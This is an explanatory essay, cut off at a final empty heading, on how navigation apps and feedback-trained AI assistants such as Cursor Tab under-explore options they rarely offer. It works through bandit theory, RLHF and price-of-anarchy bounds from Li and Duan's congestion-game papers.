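# When AI assistants learn only from the options they offer: what shortest-path navigation shows about under-exploration

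## What do a navigation app and an AI assistant have in common?

Navigation apps such as Waze and Google Maps learn how fast roads are from the people who drive on them. Waze, for example, calculates average speeds from the movements of anyone who drives with the app open. Suppose such an app rates a back road as slow because of roadworks. It sends its users down the main road, so it gets little new data on the back road. Even if the roadworks ended a month ago, the app's estimate stays the same because hardly any users have driven there since.

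An AI assistant that learns from its users' choices can end up in the same position. The code editor Cursor has a feature, Tab, that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the model on these acceptances and rejections, so that it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is high enough (25% in the paper's worked example). The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor. Most of the dropped suggestions were probably bad, but suppose the model gives one a 10% chance of acceptance when programmers would in fact accept it half the time. If it never appears, nobody can accept or reject it, so the model's estimate is unlikely to change.

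Both stories are slightly simplified. Google's *Roads Management Insights concepts* lists other sources of traffic data, including transport departments and users who report crashes, and explains that estimates for roads with few live signals rely more on historical data. Some drivers also leave the app on while ignoring its advice. The coding assistant's language model generalises, so reactions to one suggestion also change how it rates similar ones. The realistic worry is therefore that some options are tried too rarely, or in extreme cases never.

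How much is lost by leaving options untried, and when is that loss large enough to justify trying them? Game theorists have answered much of this for roads, but no established theory extends their answer to AI assistants. The comparison is an argument assembled from separate literatures on traffic routing, bandit problems, recommender systems and the training of language models, and each step needs its own justification.

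### Exploration and exploitation

Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is, even though another is expected to do better now. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best given current information. The standard model of the conflict between them is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of identical-looking slot machines (hence the name, from "one-armed bandits") with different payoffs.

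*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version of the problem. An algorithm has K possible actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from a distribution that is fixed for that arm but unknown to the algorithm. It sees only this reward, not what the other arms would have given. The goal is to maximize the total reward over all T rounds. Medical trials, the original application, show the difficulty. A doctor who always prescribes the drug with the best record so far is doing the right thing by each patient, but may never find out that the other drug is better.

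That doctor follows a myopic policy, known as greedy in bandit papers, which always picks the option with the best expected immediate result. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, gives about the simplest case in which it fails, with two actions whose payoffs never change. In a driving version of this case, everybody knows that the main road takes 30 minutes. The back road takes either 15 minutes, with probability 0.4, or 45 minutes, with probability 0.6, and nobody knows which. Its expected time is 33 minutes, so every driver takes the main road. Nobody ever tries the back road, although there is a 40% chance that it is twice as fast.

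One trial would show whether the untried road is fast or slow. The driver who makes it loses 3 minutes on average. With probability 0.4 the road is fast and every later driver saves 15 minutes, and with probability 0.6 it is slow and later drivers carry on as before. Each later driver therefore saves 6 minutes on average, so the trial is worth making even if only one other driver follows.

The discount factor, ρ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a minute in the next period counts relative to a minute now. With one driver per period, a minute saved by the next driver counts as ρ minutes today, a minute saved by the one after that counts as ρ², and so on. One minute saved by every later driver therefore adds up to ρ/(1 − ρ). The trial is worth its 3 minutes when 6ρ/(1 − ρ) is greater than 3, which happens when ρ is above one third. At ρ = 0.9, later drivers' expected gain is 54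 discounted minutes. The socially optimal policy, which minimises total discounted travel time for all present and future drivers, would then send the first driver down the back road.

Bandit researchers usually measure an algorithm by its regret, which is the total reward the best arm would have brought minus the reward the algorithm collected. If the back road is faster, the myopic policy adds 15 minutes of regret with every driver, indefinitely. Slivkins compares this kind of failure with an algorithm that picks between two arms at random until the data show with high confidence which is better, and then always picks that one. This second algorithm's worst-case regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

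### Who pays for information

But the driver who loses 3 minutes does not gain the 54. A commuter who makes the same trip every day will gain some of them, but most of the benefit still goes to strangers. Someone who explores "typically suffers all the downside of this decision", according to *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019), while many future users share the better recommendations that follow. Economists call this kind of benefit a positive externality and expect people to supply too little of it.

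A bandit algorithm gets around this by choosing the arm itself, but a navigation app can only recommend a route. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) starts from this difference, noting that many learning systems only give recommendations and that the people who receive them act in their own interest. In a model with one predictable road and one uncertain road, *Recommending Paths* (2018) finds that selfish drivers will in many cases ignore advice to take the uncertain one.

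Waze has at times rewarded exploration on a small scale. According to its community wiki, dots on the map mark roads that no user has driven since they first appeared there, and driving over the dots earns points and confirms that the road exists. In the year of its American launch, the company also put "road goodies" (hammers, cherries, presents) on spots where it had identified problems with the map. According to VentureBeat's *Mobile driving application*, drivers got extra points for passing over them, and the three highest scorers in a contest would win gift cards worth up to $500. These schemes mainly repaired the map, which is easier than tracking traffic because a road that exists today will almost certainly exist tomorrow.

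### Feedback on the chosen option only

Whether anyone needs to explore depends on what a choice reveals. Slivkins gives examples of three kinds of feedback. With full feedback, someone who buys one stock can see that evening how all the others did. With partial feedback, a shop that sells a song at one price can infer that the same customer would have bought it for less. With bandit feedback, a news website that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicks on it, but nothing about the headlines it didn't show. A coding assistant's feedback is close to the news website's.

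Selective feedback is feedback that exists only for options that somebody showed or tried. It also occurs outside software. A bank observes whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer observes job performance only after hiring, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out. Training only on the available cases can go wrong, as a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows. A model with one adjustable number accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Retraining on those cases pushes the number to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no rejected cases that could lower it.

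In recommender systems, the corresponding term is exposure bias. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) counts a model as resistant to exposure bias if the pattern of past exposure does not affect the model's long-run ranking. This standard is modest, since a resistant model's long-run ranking can still be wrong for other reasons.

Selective feedback also makes the loss hard to notice. In the back-road example, each trip on the main road takes 30 minutes, as the app predicted. Lau (2020) reports in *Google Maps 101* that Google Maps' predicted arrival times were accurate for over 97% of trips. This figure covers only the trips people made, so it can't show whether another road would have been quicker. An assistant's acceptance rate has the same limitation because it covers only the offered set, meaning the responses or suggestions the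 assistant shows a user.

### The price of anarchy

In game theory, the standard measure of how much self-interested choices harm a group is the price of anarchy (PoA). It is the worst-case ratio of the total cost when everybody chooses for themselves to the lowest achievable total cost. A ratio of 1 means that self-interested choices do no harm.

The usual illustration comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who described it in 1920. In one version, a thousand drivers want to get from a suburb to a station. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The time on the narrow road is proportional to the number of drivers using it, reaching 60 minutes if all thousand do. The narrow road is never slower, so every driver takes it and spends 60 minutes. If a planner sent half of them down each road, half would spend 60 minutes and half would spend 30, for an average of 45, the lowest any split can achieve.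 The ratio of the drivers' average to the planner's is 60/45, or 4/3.

Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any network where, as here, travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the flow. When single drivers are large enough to affect travel times, the limit is 5/2.

Pigou's drivers know both roads perfectly, so all of the loss comes from congestion. Each driver slows the others down and ignores it. The back-road example has no congestion, and its ratio is above 1 only because the back road's travel time is unknown. At ρ = 0.9, the myopic policy takes 300 discounted minutes in total, while trying the back road first takes 249 on average, a ratio of about 1.2.

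Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, model both sources of loss together. Drivers slow each other down, and they must also learn the state of roads whose condition keeps changing. The PoA is then the largest possible ratio, over all settings of the model, between the long-run discounted cost of the myopic policy and that of the socially optimal one. This extends the classic ratio to users who must learn the roads, and the 4/3 and 5/2 limits do not carry over. Because the PoA is still a worst case, a large value shows that the myopic policy can do badly in some setting but gives little information about a typical commute.

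Li and Duan say that Waze and Google Maps widely use the myopic policy. That is roughly right but simplified. In explaining how Google Maps picks routes, Lau mentions predicted traffic, the quality and size of roads, and how direct they are, but doesn't mention sending drivers down a road to find out its current conditions.

### How a language model learns from feedback

The standard method for training a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert explains in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, treated as a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The reward is a number that measures how good a response was. People can't score every response, so developers ask them to pick the better of two responses and train a second model, the reward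 model, to predict such preferences. In each round of training, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

Cursor bases the reward directly on whether users accept its suggestions. In Jackson and colleagues' simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The threshold is 25% because showing a suggestion has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when p is above 0.25.

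This sum doesn't include the value of information. A suggestion with an estimated 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, whether the estimate rests on ten thousand similar cases or on almost none. The socially optimal policy would treat those two situations very differently, because trying the suggestion would reveal almost nothing new in the first but could reveal a lot in the second.

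Lambert notes that RLHF usually sets its discount factor to 1, so later rewards count in full, but this applies only within a single response, from one piece of text to the next. Each episode is one prompt and one response, which is why Lambert compares the set-up to a bandit problem. The objective leaves out anything a response might teach that would help later users, so in routing terms it is myopic. Exploration happens only as a by-product of methods like Cursor's, which let the model's outputs vary at random and reinforce those that earn a high reward. As training makes low-rated suggestions rarer, it also reduces the number of trials that could show a low rating to be wrong.

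## Why do shortest-path recommendations leave uncertain roads untried?

So far the back road has been either permanently fast or permanently slow, so one trip was enough to find out which. Real roads ice over and thaw, so last week's report may be useless today. *Recommending Paths*, by Li, Courcoubetis and Duan, contains about the simplest model of such a road. A platform chooses between two routes. The safe path always takes the same time. The stochastic path alternates between a good state, in which it is faster than the safe path on average, and a bad state, in which it is slower on average. Nobody observes the state directly, so the platform has to infer it from what travellers experience. The model has no congestion, so travel times don't depend on how many people use a road.

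The platform's hazard belief is its current probability that the stochastic path is in its bad state. Let L and H be that path's average travel times in the good and bad states, and M the travel time on the safe path. A selfish driver takes the stochastic path only when the hazard belief is below (M − L)/(H − L). With the earlier numbers (15 minutes when the back road is fast, 45 when it is slow, 30 on the main road), this threshold is 0.5.

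Now suppose that the back road stays in its current state from one driver to the next with probability 0.9. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that anyone who drives it can tell which state it is in, which is an easier case than the paper's. If today's driver finds it slow, the hazard belief is 0.9 for the next driver, then 0.82, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.66. It keeps falling towards 0.5 as the report gets older, but never drops below it. Selfish drivers therefore never take the back road again, although it is fast half of the time.

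With a discount factor of 0.9, the socially optimal policy sends the next four drivers down the main road and the fifth down the back road. The fifth driver's trip takes 35 minutes on average, 5 more than the main road. But there is a one in three chance that the back road has become fast, in which case the next driver can expect an 18-minute trip. If it is still slow, the platform sends four more drivers down the main road before trying again. Compared with always using the main road, this policy saves about 18 discounted minutes in total, counted from the first driver after the bad report.

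In a model like this, the myopic policy can err only by using the stochastic path too little. *Recommending Paths* proves that the optimal policy takes that path whenever the myopic policy does. Without congestion, a trip on the stochastic path does not harm later drivers and may give them useful information, so any trip that benefits the driver making it is also worthwhile for drivers as a group. The paper shows that the optimal policy is itself a simple cut-off in the hazard belief only for some parameter values.

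### Adding congestion

But drivers slow each other down, which changes the answer. Li and Duan's 2025 model divides time into short slots, with at most one driver arriving in each. Each driver chooses between a safe path and one or more stochastic paths.

Each driver's choice of path affects the next driver's travel time. On the safe path, the next travel time is the current one multiplied by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which represents the traffic that has not yet cleared, plus a fixed amount if a driver has just joined. In Li and Duan's example, the coefficient is 0.6 and each driver adds 2. A travel time of 10 (they give no unit) therefore becomes 8 if the driver takes the safe path and 6 otherwise. The stochastic path follows the same rule, but its coefficient is 0.2 in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one, so a travel time of 10 becomes 2 or 12, plus 2 if a driver has just joined.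 Under this rule, the travel time on an empty safe path shrinks towards zero, so the numbers make more sense as delays than as whole journey times.

A driver on the stochastic path also reports whether there was a hazard, such as black ice or a jam. These reports are a noisy signal of the path's state. In the illustration, a driver meets a hazard with probability 0.8 when the path is in its bad state and 0.3 when it is in its good state.

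The platform then updates its hazard belief with Bayes' rule. If the belief is 0.5, the probability that the path is bad and the driver meets no hazard is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the probability that it is good and the driver meets no hazard is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. After a trip without a hazard, the belief therefore falls to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.35), or 0.22. After a hazard report, it rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or 0.73.

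Finally, the belief changes because the path may change state before the next slot. If each state persists with probability 0.9, a belief of 0.22 becomes 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.1 = 0.28. By the same calculation, a belief of 0.73 becomes 0.68.

| What happens on the stochastic path | Probability if a driver goes | Belief after the report | Belief after drift | Expected next travel time, from 10 minutes |
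|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver meets no hazard | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 6.2 |
| Driver meets a hazard | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 11.3 |
| Nobody goes | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.0 |

The two possible beliefs after a trip, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.5, which was the platform's starting belief. The two travel times average 9 minutes, which is the 7 minutes of an unused path plus the 2 that the driver adds. So a trip doesn't make the road look better on average. The trip is useful for learning because the next driver can take the road after a good report and avoid it after a bad one.

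If nobody takes the stochastic path, there is no report, and the belief only drifts towards the long-run share of time that the path spends in its bad state. Here that share is 0.5, so the belief moves from 0.68 to 0.65 and then 0.62. On real roads this drift can be fast. Li and Duan estimated how long traffic states last on several roads in Shanghai, using three hours of Baidu map data sampled every two minutes. On the North-South Elevated Road, each state persisted from one sample to the next with a probability of about 0.9. At that rate, the gap between the belief and its long-run value halves about every six minutes. On Middle Yincheng Road, where the probability is about 0.64, it halves in about one minute.

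### What each policy compares

Under the myopic rule in this model, a driver takes the stochastic path only if its expected travel time is currently shorter than the safe path's.

The socially optimal policy also uses a threshold, but it adds a term for later drivers. Let S be the total expected discounted cost to all later drivers if the current driver takes the safe path, and R the same total if the current driver takes the stochastic path. The platform should send the driver down the stochastic path when

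expected time on the stochastic path < time on the safe path + ρ(S − R).

The last term is what later drivers gain from the current driver's trip down the stochastic path. If they gain 3 minutes, the trip is worth making even when that path looks almost 3 minutes slower. If they lose 3 minutes, the driver should stay on the safe path unless the other one looks more than 3 minutes faster. The myopic rule sets this term to zero. (Li and Duan's 2025 paper prints the optimal threshold with some signs reversed. The inequality above follows from the paper's own cost equation and agrees with the proof in *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2022), an earlier version of the work.)

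### Too few trips when the belief is high, too many when it is low

Whether later drivers gain or lose depends on the hazard belief. The illustration's numbers show this even if we count only the next driver. Suppose both paths currently take about 10 minutes.

When the hazard belief is 0.8 and the stochastic path looks a few seconds slower, the myopic driver takes the safe path. The next driver does the same and spends 8 minutes there. If the first driver had taken the stochastic path, they would have lost a few seconds, but the next driver would have spent only 6 minutes on the safe path.

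When the belief is 0.1 and the stochastic path looks a few seconds faster, the myopic driver takes it. But this path is probably clearing quickly. If the first driver had not taken it, the next could have expected a trip of only 3 minutes. Instead, the next driver expects 4.9 minutes, even though the platform now has a new report.

For the next driver alone, the gain turns into a loss at a belief of just under 0.4. In Li and Duan's simulation, which counts all later drivers, the crossover is at 0.45. Above 0.45, myopic drivers take the stochastic path too rarely (under-exploration), and below 0.45 they take it too often (over-exploration). Li and Duan also prove that, in general, a crossover exists between the belief at which the two paths' expected coefficients are equal (0.4 here) and the long-run belief (0.5 here).

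Li and Duan define over-exploration and under-exploration by how often drivers take the stochastic path, whatever their reasons. "Over-exploration" is a slightly misleading name, since the drivers who crowd onto a promising road aren't trying to learn anything. Under-exploration needn't involve learning either. In the example with a belief of 0.8, the next driver takes the safe path whatever the first driver would have reported, so the 2 minutes come entirely from a shorter queue.

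The illustration also makes reports less useful than they would be on many roads. It sets the probability that a state persists at 0.5, so the hazard belief for the stochastic path returns to 0.5 in every slot, whatever anyone reported. A report only improves the estimate of the next travel time. The crossover of 0.45 is specific to this setting, but the direction of the result is more general. Congestion gives later drivers a reason to want fewer trips on a road that looks good. The two-path model of 2018 doesn't include this effect.

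### When does a road stay untried?

Drivers who take a road too rarely may still use it often enough to find out when it has improved. In the 2025 model, an unused road's expected travel time falls as long as its expected coefficient is below 1. With a long-run belief of 0.5 and coefficients of 0.2 and 1.2, the expected coefficient is 0.7, so the expected travel time falls by 30% per slot and drivers soon come back.

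The road stays untried for good only if the platform expects it to remain as slow as it is or to get slower. With the same two coefficients, it would have to be in its bad state at least 80% of the time. But in the Shanghai data, the stochastic roads spend only about half their time in that state. Li and Duan's average coefficients there are about 0.3 and 1.5, so the expected coefficient is about 0.9, and a neglected road would gradually start to look attractive again. Permanent neglect is possible in the model under particular conditions, and the worst-case bounds on the price of anarchy use such a case.

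The recovery happens partly because the platform in the 2025 model is given the long-run frequency of bad conditions on the road. *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) drops this assumption. Its platform has to learn the frequency from reports, and its belief about a road stays the same while the road is empty. Several drivers arrive in each time slot, and the platform combines their reports by majority vote. Myopic drivers again over-explore a road when the believed probability of a hazard is low and under-explore it when that probability is high. In the paper's illustration, the switch occurs at 0.3.

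In one simulation, the uncertain road is bad 45% of the time, but the platform starts with a hazard belief of 0.66. Travel time is initially 100 on the safe path and 110 on the uncertain road. The uncertain road's coefficient is 0.05 when conditions are good and 1.5 when they are bad. With a belief of 0.66, the platform predicts that the road's travel time will grow by 0.7% per slot. With the true figure of 0.45, it would predict a fall of about 30%, from 110 to 77, in one slot. The myopic policy sends nobody down the road in any of the 30 slots, and the belief stays at 0.66.

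Heavy traffic could lead even selfish drivers to try the uncertain road. In the 2024 model, drivers spread out until both roads have the same travel cost, so some would switch if the safe path became crowded enough. In the simulation, about seven drivers arrive per time slot, which raises the travel cost of the safe path from 100 to 107. The uncertain road's travel cost is 130, because the model adds 20 to the initial 110 when nobody has just reported on a road. More than 30 drivers would have to arrive at once before any of them switched.

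If the platform wrongly estimated that the road was nearly always good, it would send drivers there, and their reports of hazards could correct the estimate. An overly pessimistic estimate would last longer because the platform would send drivers elsewhere and miss the reports that could correct it.

The socially optimal policy sends some drivers down the uncertain road, and in the simulation the average belief falls to 0.45. Li and Duan prove that it always reaches the true value under this policy, provided that the cost of imprecise reports is smaller than the travel time on the safe path. In any single run, however, this recovery is hard to reconcile with the paper's update rule, which carries each belief over to the next time slot unchanged. On a road that keeps switching states, such a rule would normally push the belief towards 0 or 1 as reports accumulate, and the published curve is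 an average over several runs. The failure under the myopic policy is better supported, because it requires only that no one drives on the road.

### Do Google Maps and Waze route this way?

Li and Duan assume in their models that Google Maps and Waze use the myopic policy, and they don't test either app's recommendations in their experiments.

What navigation companies publish mostly fits this explanation. Waze says it ranks routes by the following factors, in order of importance: road restrictions, the user's preferences, road types, estimated time of arrival, and finally the route's length and number of segments. The list doesn't include how much data the app already has on a road. The first route shown is always "the one we think is the optimal route", although Waze also shows alternatives, and a driver who picks one of those supplies data on it. Waze's *We knew there was a way to make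 traffic suck less* explains that the app needs accurate data on all neighbouring roads to find the best route, but doesn't mention sending anyone to collect these data.

*Routing server*, a page of Waze's community wiki, warns that if everyone followed the app's directions and never drove a new route, Waze "might never learn that route is better". Its example is a road that most users drive at 5 pm, when traffic moves at 12 mph. At 10 am the road is clear and traffic could do 60 mph, but Waze has no data for that hour, so it assumes 12 mph all day and picks another route. The page suggests that drivers try the road themselves. It also describes a rule that discourages exploration, under which Waze adds five seconds for each junction on newly created roads until people have driven there. Waze doesn't disclose its algorithm, and the page's details may be wrong or out of date because, as it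 warns, they rely partly on observation and speculation.

Lau reports that after the lockdowns of early 2020 changed traffic around the world, Google adjusted its Maps models to prioritize traffic patterns from the previous two to four weeks. This helps with the related problem of old data by removing stale estimates faster, but it doesn't produce new observations of a road nobody has driven.

Waze also appears to explore deliberately. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, cite a recording in which Waze's president and co-founder admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. The driver's data then help the app serve later users. Kremer and colleagues point out that Waze has to be careful about how often it does this, because drivers who get too many slow routes may stop using the app.

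If the co-founder's account is right, Waze was not purely myopic at the time. But the admission is more than twelve years old and doesn't include how many trips were affected. The public evidence is consistent with routing that is myopic on nearly all trips, plus an unknown amount of exploration where data are missing. Exploration is hardly necessary on roads that get plenty of traffic anyway. The wiki's example suggests that the gaps are more likely on quiet roads, or on busy ones at unusual hours.

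Google has recently sent drivers down other roads on purpose, although to reduce congestion rather than to learn about those roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large American cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 congested road segments. On some days Google Maps routed drivers as usual, and on others it steered them away from these segments whenever an alternative took about as long. The change affected fewer than 2% of trips, and the median speed on the chosen segments rose by about 2%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the extra traffic, the gain was about 0.35%.

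The experiment addresses the congestion part of Li and Duan's model, where drivers crowd onto a road that looks good. It didn't test roads with a bad or doubtful record, because its alternatives were routes that Google expected to take about as long. Arora and Kreidieh write that all the top navigation products route each vehicle individually and that none yet optimises routes across the whole system. This supports the assumption that ordinary recommendations ignore the delay a driver causes to others.

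Some algorithms address both concerns. *Congested Bandits* (Awasthi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2023) treats each route as an arm of a bandit whose reward depends on how often the platform has recommended it recently. Its upper-confidence-bound algorithm ranks routes by an optimistic estimate, so a route with few observations gets a bonus for being uncertain, the opposite of Waze's five-second penalty. Over T rounds, with K routes and a memory of Δ rounds, the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to √(KΔT), so the average loss per trip shrinks towards zero. The paper tests the algorithm in simulations, where drivers always take the route the platform picks.

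## How much can myopic routing cost?

In the example of the permanently fast or slow back road, the myopic policy cost about 1.2 times as much as the socially optimal one. Li and Duan prove in their 2025 paper that the ratio can be far larger once road conditions change and drivers slow each other down. With at most one driver arriving per time slot, the price of anarchy is at least

1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)),

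where ρ is the discount factor and λ is the probability that a driver arrives in a given slot. If a driver arrives in every slot (λ = 1), the bound is 10 at ρ = 0.9 and 100 at ρ = 0.99. It grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

### Two roads that look equally slow

The proof uses a single bad case. Suppose, for example, that the safe road has a coefficient of 0.99 and each driver adds 1 minute to its next travel time. If one driver takes the road in every slot, a travel time of 100 minutes stays at 100, because 0.99 × 100 + 1 = 100.

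The uncertain road is in its good state 99% of the time, and each state lasts a very long time. In the good state its coefficient is 0, so all traffic clears within one slot. In the bad state its coefficient is 100. The expected coefficient is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the platform's estimate for the empty road doesn't change either. We assume it also starts at 100 minutes.

The myopic policy breaks the tie in favour of the safe road. Nobody drives on the other road, so nobody reports on it and the next driver faces the same tie. At ρ = 0.9, the total discounted travel time for all drivers is 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 minutes.

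The socially optimal policy sends the first driver down the uncertain road. This driver loses nothing on average, since both roads have the same expected travel time. With probability 0.99 the road is good, and every later driver spends only 1 minute on it. Otherwise, later drivers take the safe road. The total travel time is about 118 discounted minutes, and the myopic policy's total is 8.5 times as long.

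To get the full bound, Li and Duan let the chance of a failed trial and the travel time after a successful one both shrink towards zero. Only the first driver's 100 minutes then remain, and the ratio is 1,000/100 = 10. In other words, the bound is just the discounted number of drivers. Under the myopic policy all of them pay the full travel time, and under the optimal policy only one does. (The paper discounts the first trip in one of the two totals but not in the other. The stated bound follows if both totals treat it alike.)

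When drivers arrive less often, fewer of them repeat the mistake. At λ = 0.5, a driver arrives every two slots on average, so the discount from one driver to the next is 0.9² = 0.81 and the bound falls to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. This calculation assumes every gap between drivers is exactly two slots. With random gaps, the result is 5.5.

### What the large ratio depends on

The case needs a trial that is almost certain to succeed and then cuts travel time almost to zero. A simplified version shows how the ratio depends on these two conditions. Suppose again that the trial adds no travel time for the first driver, that it succeeds with probability p, and that success cuts all later travel times by a fraction s. If road conditions are permanent and there is no congestion, the ratio is 1/(1 − ρps).

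| Chance of success (p) | Time saved (s) | Ratio at ρ = 0.9 | Ratio at ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 99% | 8.5 | 34 |
| 90% | 90% | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With a 50% chance of halving the travel time, even unlimited patience raises the ratio only to 4/3. Patience makes the loss very large only when the untried road is nearly certain to cut the travel time to almost zero.

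In the model, such a road looks slow because it has a small chance of an enormous delay. If the road is bad only 1% of the time, its travel time has to grow a hundredfold per slot in the bad state for the expected coefficient to be 1. Real traffic jams don't grow that fast; in the Shanghai data, the average coefficient in the bad state is about 1.5.

The ratio is large only if the good state also lasts. Suppose the good state ends with probability 0.1 in each slot, after which the planner returns to the safe road permanently. At ρ = 0.9, the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.7 (somewhat more if the planner tries the road again later). Li and Duan give a much higher bound for roads whose chance of changing state fluctuates by up to σ. At λ = 1, their bound is (1 − σρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 9.1 for σ = 0.1. But the recursion in their proof describes the case above, and solving it exactly gives about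 1.7.

### When many drivers arrive together

Li and Duan's 2024 model, in which several drivers arrive in each slot, has a different bound:

2(1 − ρ^Ψ)/(2 − ρ − ρ^Ψ).

Here Ψ is the minimum number of slots before a newly discovered good road becomes as slow as the safe one. It increases when the safe road is slower, there are more uncertain roads to spread over, or fewer drivers arrive, and decreases when traffic builds up faster in the bad state. With the settings of the earlier 30-slot simulation and exactly seven drivers per slot, Ψ is about 5.1 and the bound is 1.67 at ρ = 0.99.

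The proof again starts from a tie that keeps all myopic drivers on the safe road. The planner instead spreads the drivers over the uncertain roads, which turn out to be clear. From then on everyone uses them, so they fill up. The proof conservatively assumes that conditions are bad in every later slot, so the travel time climbs back to the safe road's after Ψ slots. It counts the average travel time during this climb as half the safe road's. The planner's drivers therefore face the safe road's full travel time once and average half of it for the rest of the cycle, while the myopic drivers face the full time throughout.

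The paper's abstract gives the price of anarchy as "greater than 2", but the formula never reaches 2 for any ρ below 1. Dividing its top and bottom by 1 − ρ^Ψ gives

2/(1 + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ^Ψ)),

and the fraction in the denominator is always positive. At ρ = 0.9, the bound is at most 1.82, however long the road takes to fill up. It approaches 2 from below when ρ approaches 1 and Ψ grows without limit.

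The abstract may still be right about the true worst case, because the estimate that the new road takes half as long as the safe road on average is very cautious. Travel times that grow by a fixed percentage stay low for most of the slots and then rise steeply. Suppose the bad coefficient is 2 and the safe road's travel time is 1,000 times what one slot's drivers add. The travel times on the new road are then 0, 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, 126, 254 and 510 before they pass 1,000. They average 112, or 11% of the safe road's travel time. Over ten slots, including the trial, the travel times per driver add up to about 2,000 under the planner and about 10,000 under myopic routing. The ratio is 5, while the formula gives 1.8.

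The two bounds therefore don't prove that crowds have a milder worst case. Crowds should still lose less in ordinary conditions, for two reasons. Drivers who arrive together spread out over the roads, so some of them usually report on the one that looks slower. Li and Duan use this to explain why the gap between the myopic and optimal policies is small when many users arrive at once. Discoveries are also less useful to a crowd, because a good road soon fills up. But no one spread out in the 30-slot simulation, because the safe road never got busy enough.

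### Commuters who plan ahead

Daily commuters benefit from trying roads themselves, so one might expect them to do better than drivers who care only about the current trip. *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) studies commuters who make the same trip in every period, such as each morning, and who each minimise their own discounted cost over all future trips. One road is predictable, and N uncertain roads switch between a low and a high cost. An app shares every report with everyone.

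The price of anarchy is still unbounded. In the worst case, a tiny group of commuters tries the uncertain roads on the first day. If they find a road in its bad state, nobody tries it again, because bad conditions are expected to last. The planner instead keeps sending a tiny group until it finds a road that has become good, which adds negligible delay for the population as a whole. Everyone then switches to that road and stays there, since good conditions last even longer than bad ones.

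Let P be the probability that all the uncertain roads are bad at the start, and τ the longest the planner needs to find a good one. The bound is then

(1 − ρ + ρP)/(1 − ρ + (ρ − ρ^τ)P).

For example, for one uncertain road with P = 0.5 and τ = 10, the bound is 9.6 at ρ = 0.99 and 91 at ρ = 0.999. It grows without limit as commuters' horizons become longer relative to the road's bad spells.

Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem, because each commuter would still rather wait for somebody else's report. The model does let commuters draw lots to decide who tries a route if this leaves everyone better off in the long run, so the ratio is infinite only if they abandon that arrangement after a bad report.

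Here, having more uncertain roads lowers the bound. With five, each bad with probability 0.5, P falls to 0.03. If the search also takes a fifth as long, the bound at ρ = 0.99 drops from 9.6 to about 4. As the number of roads grows, the bound approaches 1, because at least one of the first day's trials is almost sure to succeed.

### An unbounded loss without too little exploration

Over-exploration can also cause a large price of anarchy. Li, Duan and Shroff (2026), in *When Mobile Crowdsourcing Meets Queueing Systems*, find an unbounded loss in a model where customers try the uncertain option too often. Customers arrive one at a time and choose between a reliable service with a fixed benefit and a variable one with a queue, such as a popular restaurant. They know how long the queue was at the last report and how old that report is. Anyone who finds the queue full must return to the reliable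 service and incurs a penalty for the wasted trip.

Suppose the reliable service is worth 1, getting into the full restaurant's queue as soon as a place becomes free is worth 101, and being turned away is worth −99. A place becomes free between one customer and the next with probability 0.5. The next customer's expected benefit from the restaurant is 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 99 = 1, the same as from the reliable service. Customers in this model choose the restaurant when the two are tied, so every customer goes there and gets 1 on average.

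If a planner sends every second customer to the reliable service, the queue has two periods to shrink. The chance that it is still full falls to 0.25, and the restaurant's expected benefit rises to at least 0.75 × 101 − 0.25 × 99 = 51, while customers sent to the reliable service still get 1. At ρ = 0.9, the planner's total is about 25 times the myopic total, and the ratio grows without bound as the restaurant's benefit and the penalty increase.

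Every customer in this example has a fresh report, so the problem is that customers get in each other's way, not that they lack information. The ratio also compares benefits rather than costs, so a myopic benefit close to zero can make it huge. Li and colleagues show that increasing the number of variable services limits the damage. With ten of them, nine waiting places at each and the same 0.5 service rate, their upper bound on the price of anarchy is 3.

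### What a worst-case ratio measures

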